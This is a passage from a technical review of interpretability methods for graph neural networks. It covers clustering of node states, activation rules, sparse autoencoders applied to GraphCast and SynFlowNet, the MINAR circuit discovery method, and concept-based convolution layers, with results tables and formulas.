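The networks of Xuanyuan and colleagues use sum pooling, so if training aligned their units with concepts, the pressure probably came from ReLU instead.

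ReLU can also make units inactive. In some runs, a unit's value just before the last ReLU was negative for every graph, so its output was always zero. The pooled vectors could then occupy fewer dimensions than there were features, often without much loss of accuracy. A leaky ReLU, which lets through a small part of each negative value, made these dead units much rarer. Dead units may be one reason average unit scores fell with longer training on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary.

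### Clusters of node states

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) grouped nodes instead of using units or directions. It divided the last-layer states of all nodes into $k$ clusters with k-means, which puts each node in the cluster with the nearest centre. The user chooses $k$ and looks at the five nodes closest to each centre, together with their neighbours. If the five neighbourhoods have something in common, that becomes the cluster's concept.

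They tested this on graphs with known patterns, such as a random network with 80 small "houses" of five nodes attached. The clusters separated the roof, middle and bottom nodes, and also showed whether a node was on the side of the house that joins the network. To check whether the clusters held enough information to predict a node's class, they trained a decision tree on the node's cluster alone. They also counted the node and edge changes needed to turn one example's surroundings into another's, where 0 means the surroundings are identical.

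| Data set | Network's accuracy | Accuracy from clusters | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| houses | 95.6% | 96.4% | 3.4 |
| grids | 95.2% | 100% | 0 |
| houses in two communities | 99.0% | 67.8% | 4.9 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 86.9% | 71.3% | 7.0 |
| Reddit-Binary | 89.9% | 96.7% | 5.4 |

The method clearly works on the grids. On molecules, the clusters lose much of the information in the network, and the examples in a cluster differ considerably. Part of the loss comes from the test, which predicts a whole molecule's class from one atom's cluster. *Concept Graph Convolutions* proposes predicting from the number of nodes in each cluster, which makes more sense. On Reddit-Binary, the clusters oddly seem to predict better than the network they came from. If the test counts nodes instead of graphs, large threads may have raised the score.

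One advantage of clusters over units is that k-means finds the same groups whether or not concepts line up with units, because rotating a layer doesn't change the distances between node states. But k-means assigns each node to only one cluster, while several units can fire at the same atom for different reasons. The clusters also have no formula, so a person has to name them from five examples, which carries the same risks as naming an image unit from its top pictures.

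### Rules over several units

In *On GNN explanability with activation rules*, Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) still studied units, but looked for sets of them that are active together. They count a unit as active at a node if its value there is above zero. A rule links a set of units to one of the network's two possible answers, and a graph supports the rule if all of them are active at the same node.

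In their example with four graphs and six units, unit 6 is active somewhere in every graph, so its activity alone does little to identify the class. Units 1 and 6 are active together only in the two graphs of one class. To score this rule, the method uses the probability that each unit is active at each node, given how active the unit and the node are in general. For the best node in each graph, these probabilities are 0.72 and 0.34 in one graph and 0.99 and 0.47 in the other. Their negative base-2 logarithms add up to 3.13 bits, a measure of how surprising the pattern is. The method divides this by a length penalty of 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2, which gives 1.42, and then subtracts the corresponding score for the other class, which is 0 here.

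After choosing the best rule, the method sets the probabilities that the rule covers to 1. Another rule describing the same activity then scores close to zero, which keeps near-copies off the list. This would help with the three similar nitro units that Xuanyuan and colleagues found. The method then looks for node properties or small subgraphs that are common where a rule applies and rare elsewhere. These subgraphs can contain rings, which the base concepts of the formula search cannot describe.

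Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues applied the method to three-layer GCNs with 20 units per layer and extracted at most ten rules for each layer and class. A decision tree given only the number of nodes supporting each rule could reproduce the networks' predictions with high accuracy. The search took between a few minutes and two days.

Rules can help explain units that mean little alone, but they ignore how strongly a unit fires. That could be a serious loss, because Pertl and colleagues suspect that networks distinguish overlapping features partly by their strength. Rules also still depend on the units, so if a concept lies along a direction with both positive and negative weights, the matching set of active units may differ at every node.

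### Sparse autoencoders for weather and molecules

Sparse autoencoders search for such directions without a list of concepts. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applies one to GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast covers the globe with 40,962 nodes and passes messages between them in 16 layers. The autoencoder learned 4,096 directions for the eighth layer from 40 years of weather data, and at most 32 of them are active at any node.

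One direction follows individual tropical cyclones, including Hurricane Ida in 2021. A classifier based on this direction alone reached an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single unit. The unit's result is better than chance, although MacMillan and Ouellette call it essentially random. Nodes without a cyclone outnumber those with one by about 10,000 to 1, so labeling every node a cyclone would give an F1 of 0.0002. Even a unit that caught 90% of the cyclone nodes and fired on only 2% of the others would have an F1 of about 0.01. The direction is still far more useful than the unit because it rarely raises false alarms.

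They also changed the direction's strength while the model was making a forecast. The predicted storms grew stronger or weaker with it, in physically consistent ways. The model therefore uses the direction for something closely related to cyclones, which an overlap score could not have shown.

Other directions are harder to judge. Two follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast does not receive as input. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice extent, but they point out that they have shown only a correlation, and many things in polar regions change with the seasons. Some directions follow the arrangement of GraphCast's nodes, only some of which have long-range connections. A feature in a graph network may therefore describe the graph that the designers built instead of anything in the data.

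MacMillan and Ouellette ran the control missing from the 2022 unit study by training an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. The directions it found also showed daily and yearly rhythms, so these rhythms come from the weather data and are not evidence of learning. The random model's most active directions mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, while the trained model's resembled weather patterns. This comparison was visual, but it suggests that training contributed something.

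A similar control gave a much less encouraging result for molecules. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a graph transformer that builds drug-like molecules from purchasable ingredients. They trained an autoencoder with 1,024 directions on the pooled vectors of 32,054 molecules. Separate directions responded to fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. The 30 molecules that most activated each direction all contained its element, compared with at most 17% of 30 molecules that did not activate it. Another direction responded to boron, which occurs in only 0.3% of the molecules.

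Removing a single direction typically damaged the prediction of one chemical property 8 to 23 times as much as the prediction of others. But A S and colleagues measured this with their own linear probes and did not generate new molecules, so they could not tell whether SynFlowNet uses the directions.

The same probes did almost as well on all 11 properties when run on an untrained network of the same design. For drug-likeness, the property that SynFlowNet's training rewards, they explained 58.1% of the variation without training and 58.6% with it. Evidently a network can make chemical properties easy to read off just by combining atom types and bonds. This supports the suspicion that some of the high unit scores in the 2022 study owe little to training, although the two studies used different networks and measures. Nobody has trained an autoencoder on the untrained SynFlowNet, so the halogen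 directions in the trained network may not come from training either.

The directions were also unstable. When A S and colleagues retrained the autoencoder from different random values, the best match for a direction had an average cosine of 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random sets of directions. Only 2.7% had a match above 0.5. Most of these directions are therefore specific to one run of the autoencoder, whereas a unit stays the same between analyses.

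### Circuits in networks that run algorithms

None of these methods shows how one unit's activation leads to another's. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, looked for circuits, small sets of connections between units that are enough to do a task. They began with shortest paths, which the Bellman–Ford algorithm computes by repeating one update at every node:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in N(v)} (d_u + w_{uv}).$$

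Here $d_v$ is the estimated distance from the starting node to $v$, and $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The neighbours of $v$ include $v$ itself, with an edge of length 0. The update has the same form as a message-passing layer that takes the minimum over neighbours.

To find the circuit, MINAR compares the network's behaviour on a graph with its behaviour on a corrupted copy, which has the same nodes and edges but different input values. For a connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, the score is

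$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v} (z'^{\,v}_i - z^v_i)\, g^v_j,$$

where $z_i^v$ and $z'^{\,v}_i$ are the activations of unit $i$ at node $v$ before and after the corruption, and $g_j^v$ is the rate at which the difference in output grows with unit $j$. If unit $i$ changes from 2 to 5 and the rate is 0.1, the node contributes 0.3. This estimates the effect of a connection without removing thousands of them one by one. One weakness is that contributions of 0.3 and −0.3 at two nodes cancel out, so a connection that matters at both can get a score of zero.

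MINAR adds up the scores over many graphs and builds the circuit from complete paths between input and output. In a two-layer network trained for shortest paths, it found a circuit of 10 connections out of 18,240. The circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578, and removing it raised the error to about 21,900. These results are much stronger evidence of what the network uses than any unit label. But this was a very favourable case, because the training penalised unnecessary weights and earlier work had predicted exactly this circuit.

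A network trained on two tasks gave a more surprising result. In addition to distances, it had to say which nodes the starting node could reach within two steps, and it got every test case right. The circuit showed that it computed its answer from a single unit that holds the distance:

$$\text{reachable} = 2.65 - 0.293 \times \text{distance unit}.$$

The answer is yes when the result is positive, that is, when the unit's value is below about 9. On the test graphs, a thresholded version of this unit would have matched the concept "reachable" perfectly. But if the unit holds distances in their original scale, the network would classify a node one step away along an edge of length 20 as unreachable. Reading the connections revealed this potential error, which neither test accuracy nor a score for the unit could have shown.

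He and colleagues also studied a larger network, with 99,712 connections, trained on seven graph algorithms. Circuits for related tasks overlapped, such as those for the three algorithms that use edge lengths. Using a simpler score, based on how sensitive the output is to each weight, often produced circuits at least as good as those from MINAR's main method. These circuits contained hundreds of connections, and finding them does not explain what each unit computes. For tasks on molecules, which have no textbook algorithm to compare with, people would still have to label the units in a circuit.

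### Layers that pass messages between concepts

A network can also be designed so that its intermediate values are easier to read. *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (Magister, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) does this by building the clustering into the network. The network turns each node's state into positive numbers that add up to 1, divides these by the largest, and counts every entry of at least 0.5 as a yes. A state of (2.2, 1.8) becomes (0.60, 0.40), then (1, 0.67), then (yes, yes). Nodes with the same pattern belong to the same concept, and the network predicts the class from these concepts with logical rules. A person who sees that a node has the wrong concept can correct it and let the network predict again, which is not possible with clusters found after training.

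*Concept Graph Convolutions* applies the idea at every layer. Each node has an ordinary state $u$ and a concept vector $q$, and the layer mixes the two before passing them on:

$$h = (1-\eta)\,Wu + \eta\, Wq.$$

The weight of each neighbour is also a mixture, with a share $1-\gamma$ from the usual GCN formula and a share $\gamma$ from attention between the two nodes' concepts. The network learns $\eta$ and $\gamma$, and a "pure" version uses only concept vectors. One can then follow how a node's concept changes from layer to layer and which neighbours contributed to it.

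Concepts often have little effect on the choice of neighbours. Training encouraged a $\gamma$ of 0.8, but it stayed below 0.4 on most of the data sets with house or ring patterns. In one example, a node at the bottom of a house gave attention of 0.48 and 0.34 to its neighbours in the house and 0.18 to a neighbour outside it. Attention hardly affected the message because $\gamma$ was only 0.10, even though these values look like a sensible explanation. All three neighbours also had the same concept vector, including the one outside the house.

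*Concept Graph Convolutions* reports accuracy as good as that of standard layers. On Mutagenicity, the mixed and pure versions reached 77.4% and 77.7%, compared with 75.6% for GCN. But the GCN in this comparison also had to compress its states into concept vectors after the convolutional layers. The ordinary network in the *GCExplainer* study reached 86.9% on the same molecules. On the houses in two communities, it reached 99.0%, compared with 82.7% for the best concept layers. The networks differed in other ways too, so these gaps are only a rough guide, but concept layers may well reduce accuracy somewhat.

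People also have to name the concepts. The network determines which nodes share a concept, but someone has to look at examples to find out whether that concept is "bottom of a house" or something that coincides with it.
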